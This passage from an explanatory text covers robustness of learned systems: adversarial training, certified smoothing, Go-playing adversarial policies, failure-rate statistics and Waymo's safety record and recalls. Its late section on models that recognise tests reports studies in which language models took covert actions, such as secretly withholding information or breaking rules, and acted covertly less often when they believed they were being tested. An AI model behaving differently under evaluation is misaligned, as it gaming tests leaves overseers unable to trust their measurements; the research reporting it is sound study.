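where y_i is the correct label for picture x_i. *Auto-ART* (2026), which combines a literature survey with a testing tool, credits Madry and colleagues with this formulation and with the usual test on CIFAR-10, in which every colour value may change by up to 8/255.

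For each small batch of pictures, the training program starts with a random disturbance, then changes it in perhaps ten gradient-sign steps to raise the loss. It keeps the correct labels and adjusts the network to lower the loss on the altered pictures. For the next batch, it calculates new disturbances using the adjusted network.

This resembles the worst-group training described earlier, but it uses the worst version of each picture instead of the worst group of pictures, so pictures of crouching workers get no more weight than any others.

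Ten steps may not find the worst change, so adversarial training offers no guarantee. A network can also learn to make its gradient useless to the attacker, so it looks robust even though harmful changes still exist. Researchers therefore usually test with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradient. According to *Auto-ART*, AutoAttack's developers retested more than 50 defended networks and found that many published results were more than 10 percentage points too high.

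### What robustness costs

Each attack step takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so training with ten attack steps takes roughly eleven times as long. This kind of training also needs much more data. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), added 50 million artificial pictures to CIFAR-10's 50,000 real ones. Without artificial pictures, a smaller version of their network got 77.2% of ordinary pictures right and 56.9% of attacked ones. With nine artificial pictures for every real one, the figures rose to 94.4% and 73.8%.

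Their largest network reached 95.76% on ordinary pictures and 74.97% under AutoAttack. That is close to the best result in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared 186 adversarially trained networks from the public ranking RobustBench with networks trained in the ordinary way. The most robust networks in that comparison scored as follows.

| Dataset | Permitted change per value | Ordinary pictures | Under AutoAttack | Best ordinary network, no attack |
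|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

On CIFAR-10, one of the easiest image collections in use, an attacker can still defeat the best network in this ranking on about a quarter of the pictures. The newest network listed dates from 2024, so somebody may have done better since.

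The last column overstates the loss of accuracy from adversarial training, because the best ordinary networks often have a different design from the adversarially trained ones. When Bunzel compared networks of the same or a similar design, adversarial training lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. For about half of the networks, he had no exact match and used a related design. With only exact matches, the CIFAR-100 figure falls to 14.0 and the other two hardly change. The ImageNet figure may be too low, because he deliberately used accuracies from the older of two published training recipes.

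Researchers disagree about whether this trade-off is unavoidable. Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis from 2019 that says it is, and later work that claims to reconcile the two goals. Wu and colleagues improved accuracy both with and without an attack by using more data and training, which suggests that at least part of the loss of ordinary accuracy comes from having too little of both. But *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still reports a modest loss and calls it a common trade-off.

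For the detector beside the robot arm, the drawback of adversarial training is clearer than its benefit. Suppose the training raised the share of worker pictures in which the detector misses the worker from 3% to 8% in everyday use. In return, the detector would resist an attacker who can alter every pixel by a small amount. But an attacker with that much control over the camera feed could instead replace it with an old picture of an empty floor, and adversarial training would not help.

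A robust network may still classify what it is shown differently from the person working with it. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examined 21 robust ImageNet classifiers and, as its title indicates, found that resistance to small disturbances does not guarantee that a network categorises images as people do.

### Adversarial training for robots

Unlike a classifier's mistake, which affects one answer, a robot's mistake moves the robot and changes its next camera images. Steering errors, like missed detections of a worker, may do no harm when scattered, but if they all occur in one bend, the vehicle leaves the road.

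In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021), Lechner and colleagues examined how the lost accuracy affects a robot's behaviour. They found that adversarial training gave controllers new patterns of error, which made them perform significantly worse. Even the best-performing controllers could crash the robot when shown adversarial patterns.

In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022), the same researchers tested whether newer training methods had solved the problem. They used three tasks: driving in a realistic simulator, mobile robot navigation and gesture recognition. The newer methods improved the trade-off somewhat, but the loss of ordinary performance was still about ten times as large as the gain in robustness.

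These results are several years old and used networks that are small by current standards. The artificial pictures that helped on CIFAR-10 might also help train robots, but the generator would have to produce sequences in which each picture follows from the robot's last movement, which is harder than producing single pictures.

Newer robots can also take instructions in ordinary language, such as "hand me the small screwdriver". The network must link the words to the right object in the picture, and an attacker can disturb the words or the picture. *Auto-ART* describes an analysis of software agents that work with both pictures and text. Under adversarial disturbance, the analysis found systematic weaknesses in this linking step and in the agents' use of tools. The same weaknesses would matter more in a robot, because a wrong arm movement is harder to undo than a wrong click.

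### A guarantee from random noise

In randomised smoothing, the user makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. Developers normally train the network on noisy pictures as well, since it would otherwise do badly on them. The answer comes with a certificate that it would stay the same if the original picture were changed by less than a certain amount, unlike the certificates in the previous section, which cover a certain number of planted training examples.

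Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the formula for the certified radius in 2019. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common answer on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The answer cannot change if the picture moves by an L2 distance of less than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

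With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, this gives

R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16

We can see why by treating the noisy copies as a cloud around the original picture. In the worst case, the boundary between "worker" and "empty" is flat and the attacker moves the picture straight towards it. If 99% of the cloud is on the "worker" side, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre, or 2.33 × 0.5 = 1.16. More than half of the cloud stays on the "worker" side until the centre crosses the boundary.

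The user has to estimate p_A from a sample. Even if every copy gets the answer "worker", it takes 688 copies to be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.99. With 100 copies that all get this answer, the certified radius is about 0.75, and with ten it is almost zero. A robot controller would have to process all the copies before the worker reaches the arm.

An L2 distance of 1.16 combines the changes to all 150,528 values in the picture. Spread evenly, it allows each value to change by only 0.003 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), which is less than one of the 255 steps in which cameras usually record brightness. The other distances in this table are for invented examples.

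| Change to a picture of 224 × 224 pixels | L2 distance |
|---|---|
| Certified radius | 1.16 |
| Every colour value changes by one step of 255 | 1.52 |
| One pixel turns from black to white | 1.73 |
| Glare brightens a patch of 20 × 20 pixels by half the range | 17.3 |
| A new jacket changes 40 × 80 pixels by 0.3 per value | 29.4 |
| Thin fog changes every value by 0.1 | 38.8 |

The certificate does not cover fog, glare or new clothing, because they change the picture far more than the radius allows, even though they would hardly confuse a person. Stronger noise cannot solve this, because certifying a distance of 38.8 with the same probabilities would require σ to be almost 17 times the full brightness range, and noise that strong would completely hide the worker.

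Like the voting certificates, this one guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right.

### Training on varied conditions

Developers usually deal with fog and new clothing through data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training pictures. A program might brighten, blur or crop the pictures, or cover part of the worker with a grey rectangle that stands in for a shelf. Each copy's label must still be correct. If the program crops a picture, it must also adjust the box around the worker, and if it covers the worker completely, the label "worker" is wrong.

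Domain randomisation applies the same idea in a simulator. For each training run, the program randomly picks the floor texture, the colour of the overalls, the position of the lamps, the weight of the objects and the friction in the joints. If the overalls can be any colour, the network cannot use colour to detect a worker and has to rely on shape. The drawback is that the network also makes less use of helpful clues, such as orange vests in a factory where everyone wears one.

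Both methods minimise the average loss over the variations, whereas adversarial training minimises the worst-case loss. Suppose a detector has a loss of 0.10 in most light but 1.00 in low sun, which occurs in 1% of the training pictures. Reducing the low-sun loss to 0.10 would lower the average by 0.0090, slightly less than the 0.0099 from reducing the loss in all other light from 0.10 to 0.09. If the developer raises the share of low-sun pictures to 10%, the same low-sun improvement lowers the average by 0.09, compared with 0.009 for the improvement in other light.

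Random variation also covers only the conditions that developers think to include. Tocchetti and colleagues mention that Tesla's Full Self-Driving system once mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. Nobody had attacked the car, and a developer listing variations could easily have left out a low yellow moon.

Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, argue that a claim of robustness means little unless it specifies which changes the model should withstand and how much its performance may drop. One measure divides accuracy on the changed images by accuracy on the originals. A detector whose accuracy falls from 97% to 90% when there is dust on the lens scores 0.93. The ratio can mislead, because a detector that is only 60% accurate both with and without dust gets a perfect score of 1.

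### Special methods or broader data

Since the 2010s, researchers have proposed many training methods for distribution shift. Most use data from several sources, such as different hospitals or cameras, and try to make the network rely on features that work in all of them. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned a range of these methods with equal care and tested each on a source it had not trained on. Ordinary training on the pooled data did about as well. Many earlier gains had apparently come from comparisons with poorly tuned ordinary training.

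A fair test also has to allow for the fact that better networks tend to do better everywhere. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe a measure called effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted data − accuracy expected from the original data

The expected accuracy comes from the results of many other networks. Suppose detectors that find 95% of workers in their own factory typically find 80% in a second factory, and detectors that find 97% in their own factory typically find 85% in the second. A developer applies a special method to a 95% detector, which then finds 97% of workers in its own factory and 85% in the second. Performance in the second factory has risen by 5 points, but effective robustness is zero, because any other improvement from 95% to 97% would probably have produced the same gain there.

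More recent figures suggest that the choice of network and data can matter a great deal. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) put 36 networks through tests that included ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with added noise, blur, fog, snow and similar disturbances. Failure rates ranged from 9.6% to 56.9%.

| Network | Training pictures, in millions | Failure rate on ImageNet-C |
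|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 | 39.3% |
| BEiT v2, base size | 1.2 | 19.6% |
| BEiT v2, base size | 14 | 16.8% |
| DINOv2, smallest | 142 | 28.3% |
| DINOv2, largest | 142 | 9.6% |
| SigLIP, base size | 22,000 | 37.5% |

The two BEiT networks differ mainly in their data, and training on about twelve times as many pictures cut the failure rate by less than 3 percentage points. The largest DINOv2 network failed about a third as often as the smallest, although both trained on the same carefully selected collection. SigLIP trained on more than 150 times as many pictures as DINOv2 and failed almost four times as often as the largest DINOv2 network. The networks also differ in their training methods, so this is not a controlled experiment, but it is evidence against the idea that more pictures are enough.

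None of this evidence compares the special methods directly with today's large networks. I would still have the factory start with a large general-purpose network, train it further on the factory's own frames from every shift and season, and adopt a special method only if it shows positive effective robustness in a second factory. It is also easier to check a few hundred frames of a worker crouching in fog than to check a claim about invariant features.

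### Strong players with weak spots

A system that outperforms humans can still perform poorly in unfamiliar conditions. The National Academies committee describes racing drones whose learned controller beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a slight change to the track, human champions easily beat the drones.

The board game Go provides the clearest evidence, because the rules are exact and researchers can train an opponent to look for weaknesses. Two players take turns placing stones and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. It chooses each move with a neural network and a search through possible continuations, and it plays better than any human even when it examines only 64 positions per move.

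*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program trained against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could look up what KataGo's network would do in any position. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, it won 97.3% of games even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. The attacker lost to human amateurs. It beat KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, a danger KataGo did not detect in time.

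Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had already begun using positions with such rings to start a small share of the program's practice games, at first 0.08%. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving, with 18% of the defender's practice games played against the latest attacker. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the old kind. They then trained new attackers against each defence.

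| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift", in which KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
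| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

A defended program almost always beat the attackers it had trained against, and more search usually made it harder to beat. The first attacker in the table won 27% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions, according to *Beyond the Board*, an account by the research organisation FAR.AI. The separately trained attacker won 4% at 4,096 positions. But new attacks took relatively little computing. The gift attack used 6% as much as had gone into KataGo, and the separately trained attacker used less than 5% as much as had gone into its victim.

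These failures are hard to attribute to a trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy. Tseng and colleagues point out that Go has no fundamental conflict between the two, because a sound move is sound against any opponent. The defended programs had seen many rings, but they had learned to handle particular versions without learning the general rule that lets a human amateur deal with all of them.

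*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that adversarial training of a program that corrects errors in quantum computers cut an attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%. A newly trained attacker then found a different weak point, which accounted for most of its successes.

Tseng and colleagues suggested that training against a population of varied opponents might work better than ordinary self-play. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this idea in a two-player game. Programs trained against a population were harder to exploit than a program trained on its own, but a new attacker eventually won more than half its games against every one of them.

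KataGo's record against people was a good measure of how it played in the positions people usually reach, but it did not reveal the program's weakness with ring-shaped groups of stones. Similarly, a detector's accuracy on ordinary shifts may not show whether it would detect a worker crouching behind a pallet truck. The attackers' win rates against KataGo cannot be used to estimate how often a detector would miss a worker, because nobody beside the robot arm is training an attacker.

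In simple games, researchers can measure such gaps exactly. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) used Connect Four and Chomp, for which a computer can determine the perfect move. Programs that learned by playing against themselves played very well overall but persistently fell short of perfect play, and training on the known solutions substantially reduced the gap. A factory's engineers have no list of correct answers for everything a worker might do, so they have to estimate how often their detector fails from a limited number of observations.

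## Estimating a failure rate from tests and use

The simplest evidence about a failure rate is a run of tests in which nothing goes wrong. Suppose a worker walks up to the robot arm n times and the arm slows down every time. If the detector fails with probability p on each approach, and the approaches are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which the run would happen only 5% of the time:

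(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 approaches without a failure, the 95% upper limit is therefore one failure in 1,000 approaches. For the safety integrity levels in IEC 61508, the rule gives these minimum test lengths:

| Level | Failure rate must be below | Failure-free approaches needed | Time at six approaches an hour |
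|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 5 hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 hours |

The 95% confidence means that a detector with a failure rate above the limit would pass the test less than 5% of the time. The chance that this detector's failure rate is below the limit is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how good such detectors usually are.

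A detector also needs a true failure rate well below the limit to have a good chance of passing. If the rate is one in 1,000, the detector will get through 3,000 approaches without a failure only 5% of the time. At one in 10,000, it will do so 74% of the time. One failure in the test raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the factory would need about 4,700 approaches in all to support the same claim.

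### One failure in a billion hours

For a function that works continuously, the same rule applies to hours. Showing a rate below one failure in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single unit. Ten thousand identical units would need 34 years, by which time they would be obsolete.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA drew this conclusion for software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also rejected two ways around the problem. The first is to extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, but this also takes far too much testing to reach such low rates. The second is to run several separately written programs and combine their outputs by vote. This would greatly reduce the failure rate if the programs failed independently, but nobody can test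 enough to establish that they do. Two person detectors trained on the same frames would probably both miss the crouching worker.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They considered an observer who begins with no useful information about the failure rate. If the observer treats all rates as equally plausible and then sees t hours without a failure, the probability that the next s hours will also be free of failures is

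t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%. The chance of completing a ten-hour shift without a failure is 99.0%, but a factory runs hundreds of shifts a year. To show that the probability of failure in the next hour is one in a billion, an observer needs either about a billion hours of failure-free operation or good reasons for confidence before the test began.

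These arguments also apply to learned components, because they do not depend on how the software was produced. They do not rule out very safe systems. The National Academies committee cites a 2022 fatality risk for commercial jets of 0.11 per million flights, at which a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. Airlines can measure such a rate because they operate millions of flights, but it is difficult to demonstrate before an aircraft enters service.

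### How far a car must drive

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the rule to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would need

3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

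Measuring the rate is harder than putting a limit on it. An estimate within 20% of the true value requires data on roughly 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a company can estimate the injury rate after far fewer miles. Simulated miles are cheaper than road miles, but someone first has to show that the simulator is enough like the road.

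Kalra and Paddock's calculation was about the future, but Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, now has a comparable mileage. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its Safety Impact website compares the crashes on those miles with those human drivers would have had on similar streets.

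| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The company's researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, published an earlier version of this comparison in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, after 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. With almost five times the mileage, these figures are 93%, 86% and 96%. The reduction is smaller for front-to-rear injury crashes, at 48%. The counts include crashes regardless of fault.

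Waymo supplies the data and most of the analysis, but it publishes files that others can use to check the results, and US law requires it to report these crashes. The Los Angeles Times reports in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) that its own analysis of federal data found a falling crash rate per mile.

An estimate of relative safety depends on which human drivers are used as the baseline. Waymo compares its cars with all drivers in the areas where it operates, including drunk and distracted ones. This comparison is right for judging whether replacing typical driving would reduce injuries, but a careful driver in a new car is a harder standard. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo describes as still under peer review, its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from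 model years 2018 to 2021. So newer cars explain little of the difference. Waymo has no equivalent mileage data for sober, attentive drivers.

Location matters more. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rates in the two cities are close, at 0.67 and 0.56, but they are 90% and 71% below the benchmarks. Waymo therefore weights the benchmark by the parts of each city where its cars drive. It cannot yet do the same for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

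The benchmark also needs a correction for crashes that nobody reported to the police. Based on a US government estimate, Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 and the reduction from 82% to about 74%.

A simpler mistake is to compare a self-driving fleet's crash rate with the wrong baseline. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. If an analyst used 1.9, a fleet that crashed as often as everyone else would look about 75% worse.

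### Outcomes too rare to judge

Waymo's figures imply about three serious-injury crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. With so few crashes, the exact number is partly luck. If we treat the human benchmark as exact, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%, so the cars are very probably much safer than human drivers on this measure.

At the death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles. Zero deaths would only just count as significantly fewer, because a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5% chance of causing none and a 20% chance of causing at most one. Waymo considers the mileage too small to compare fatal crashes separately, so it includes them with serious injuries.

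The fleet has therefore come within 4 million miles of Kalra and Paddock's distance but has not answered their question. Their rate is also national and covers every type of road, whereas the benchmarks on Waymo's website cover only surface streets. Analysts have raised a related limitation, that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

### Failures that appeared only in service

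In July 2025, Waymo's driving system passed 100 million miles. That autumn, the US road safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation after media reports of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. NHTSA (2025) reasoned that a fleet covering two million miles a week had probably driven around stopped school buses before.

In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 robotaxis to update their software. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped for a school bus, or were about to, could drive on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The affected software was first released on 20 August 2025, so the 100 million miles driven before then had not tested that version.

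The update did not end the problem. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining school-bus incidents in Austin from January 2026. In November NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked, because most of the known violations had occurred after Waymo said every car had it (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, The Straits Times, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

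That reply is hard to evaluate without knowing how many stopped school buses the cars have met since March. Showing that a car wrongly passes fewer than one in 1,000 stopped buses would take about 3,000 encounters without a violation. Somebody would have to check every encounter, because the police don't issue citations for violations that nobody records.

Waymo has since issued more recalls:

| Recall | What the cars did | Vehicles | What happened next |
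|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drove on while a school bus was still stopped | 3,067 | More violations; new investigation in November 2026 |
| April 2026 | Slowed, then drove into standing water on faster roads | 3,791 | Pause in Georgia and Texas in May |
| June 2026 | Entered closed freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Freeway driving resumed in July; California banned it in November |
| November 2026 (two recalls) | Entered closed freeway lanes; did not stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | Hand-signal update complete; closed-lane remedy still in development |

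The flood recall came after an empty car entered a flooded road in San Antonio on 20 April. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions while it worked on a full remedy, the Los Angeles Times reports in *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). The June recall followed at least 13 incidents in Phoenix and San Francisco, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026).

Waymo put its cars back on freeways in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). In November, three of them entered another construction closure, near Burlingame, California. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from freeways and called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026). Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide. The two November recalls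 covered its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

These failures are compatible with the good crash figures because most of them injured nobody, so they hardly affect a count of injuries. Waymo says the incidents in closed freeway lanes involved no collisions, according to The Straits Times article *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). Those incidents also occurred on roads that the comparison with human drivers leaves out. People drive past stopped school buses too, but Waymo's website has no human benchmark for that, so its figures cannot show whether people or Waymo's cars do it more often.

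Such surprises can continue for a long time. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 different situations each cause one failure per 100 million miles. Together they cause one failure every 100,000 miles. If the company finds and completely fixes ten of them, 99% of the failures remain, and most of the next failures will be of kinds it has never seen.

### Adding evidence from before the test

Both 1993 papers left developers asking what else might justify confidence. Bayesian inference combines the test results with a prior, which describes how probable each failure rate seemed before the test. The conclusion depends on the prior, and few people can honestly say how probable they consider each possible failure rate of a robot arm.

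Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues developed in a 2011 paper, requires much less. The assessor makes one or two limited statements, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic prior that agrees with them. For example, an engineer might be 90% confident before the test that the detector fails in at most one approach in 10,000, and want to reach 95% confidence that it fails in at most one in 1,000.

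Write θ for the prior confidence (90%), ε for the rate in the first statement (0.0001) and p for the required rate (0.001). After n approaches without a failure, the most pessimistic prior gives the test as little influence as possible. It puts the probability θ exactly at ε, the worst rate the first statement allows. It puts the rest just above p, where a detector is unacceptable but most likely to survive the test. The confidence that the engineer can still claim is

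θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Setting this to 95% gives the length of the test:

| Prior confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 | Failure-free approaches needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 75% | 2,050 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

With 90% prior confidence, the factory can stop testing after 830 approaches instead of 3,000. In Kalra and Paddock's problem, 90% prior confidence in a rate ten times better than the human rate would cut the required distance from 275 million miles to about 76 million. With prior confidence of 50% or less, the test is longer than the 3/n rule requires. The two results are consistent because the 3/n rule does not give the probability that this detector is good enough.

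The reduction in testing is justified only if the prior confidence is. If the engineer claimed 90% confidence when the evidence justified only 50%, the 830 approaches would justify about 68% confidence instead of 95%. For ordinary software, the prior confidence might come from a proof that the program meets its specification, or from the record of earlier products built the same way. A person detector has no full specification to check it against. Its accuracy on held-out pictures is some evidence, but a set with few crouching workers can hardly justify 90% confidence in a failure rate of one per 10,000 approaches.

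A single failure of the detector also reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero. The first statement allows the failure rate to be exactly zero, and the most pessimistic prior puts the whole 90% there. The failure rules out a rate of zero and leaves only unacceptable rates. Zhao, Robu and colleagues, who applied the method to self-driving cars in 2019, therefore also assumed that no car's failure rate could be below some small value.

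### When the estimate no longer applies

All these calculations are valid only if the test cases come up as often as they do in real use, the system stays the same, and somebody scores every result correctly.

The first condition fails when the work changes. Suppose workers crouched in only 30 of the factory's 3,000 test approaches, or 1%. The 3/n rule then gives an upper limit of 10% on the failure rate for crouching workers, compared with 0.1% for all approaches. If the detector misses 2% of crouching workers and nobody else, it fails once in 5,000 approaches and had a 55% chance of passing the test. If the factory then starts making a product with screws near the floor, and workers crouch in 20% of approaches, the same software fails once in 250 approaches. That is four times the limit that the test appeared to establish.

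A factory that records workers' poses during the test can notice this and calculate a separate limit for each pose, but it can't do the same for conditions it didn't think to record. A robotaxi company has the same problem whenever it enters a new city or starts driving on freeways. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The National Academies committee notes that such a case depends on defining an operating environment similar to the one considered during design.

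The second condition fails whenever developers retrain the network. Retraining changes internal values throughout the network, so it can introduce new mistakes even when the average error rate falls. If errors on a test set of 10,000 pictures fall from 300 to 250, the new network may still get 100 pictures wrong that the old one got right, and those 100 could include most of the pictures of crouching workers.

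Frequent retraining therefore limits how low a failure rate a factory can demonstrate by testing. At six approaches an hour, day and night, a detector meets about 4,400 approaches in a month. If the factory retrains it monthly, no version can gather enough evidence to put the upper limit below about one failure in 1,500 approaches. Even a large fleet of cars has the same difficulty demonstrating a low death rate. Waymo's cars drove roughly 4 million miles a week in spring 2026, so a version in use for six weeks would cover 24 million miles. If no deaths occurred, the upper limit on the death rate would be one in 8 million miles, while the rate for human drivers is about one in 92 million.

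Waymo pools data from all its software versions for this reason, as researchers have commonly done for earlier safety technology such as automatic emergency braking. The pooled figure describes the fleet's past performance. Applying it to the latest version requires an argument that the update did not reduce safety, based on what the developers changed and which old tests they repeated. Waymo makes that judgement through separate checks and a safety case before each release.

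Conservative Bayesian inference can incorporate this argument. The old version's record supports the failure rate ε, and θ is the confidence that the new version is no worse. The school-bus recall is a reason not to set θ too high.

The third condition fails when somebody records a failure as a success. Test sets contain wrong labels, and in everyday use there may be no labels. A detector that misses a worker leaves no entry in its own log, so the factory needs a second sensor or a person to notice the miss. A knocked depth camera that serves as both detector and scorer would catch none of its own failures. If the scorers catch only half of all failures, a record with no failures supports a limit of 6/n instead of 3/n.

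How failures are scored matters most when there are few of them. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms a serious injury or a death, and marks it "unknown" if it has not obtained the report in time. Two more serious crashes would raise the count from three to five and lower the reduction from 95% to 91%. People outside the company did much of the scoring for the school buses, and Austin's school district alone documented 19 violations.

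### Models that recognise a test

A system can also appear to meet all three conditions but behave differently in a test than in use. Even software without machine learning can do this. In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and switch on their full pollution controls only during the test.

Similar behaviour can arise in some language models without anyone programming it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

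Schoen and colleagues, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), found that models can behave differently when they recognise a test. They tested OpenAI models for covert actions, such as secretly withholding information or breaking a rule. Special training cut the rate of covert actions for one model, o3, from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they were probably being tested. Experiments on that reasoning showed that models acted covertly less often when they believed they were being tested than when they did not. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the tests.

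Both studies used models that are now more than a year old, and the problem has probably grown since. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, by a panel of experts, concluded that models had come to distinguish tests from real use more often, and that this makes testing before release less reliable.

The effect on a failure rate can be large. Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests and never fails in those. Only the remaining tests provide any evidence about real use, so the upper limit after n tests without a failure becomes

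3 / ((1 − r) × n)

With 3,000 tests and r = 0.9, the upper limit on the failure rate is one in 100 instead of one in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, the tests set no limit on the failure rate in use. Testers seldom know r, because a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

A person detector can depend on details that occur only in tests, even though it has no concept of a test. If the same supervisor stages every approach in the same orange jacket, the detector may do well because of the jacket. Testers of both detectors and language models can instead use cases recorded in real use. But a recording cannot react to what the system does, and the lack of a natural reply to an instruction may give a language model another sign that it is in a test.

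## Searching for failures by simulation and proof

A rare failure can take thousands of years to appear, so developers also search for failures. They can stage difficult situations, make dangerous events more common in a simulator, or try to prove that a certain failure cannot happen.

### Testing by scenario

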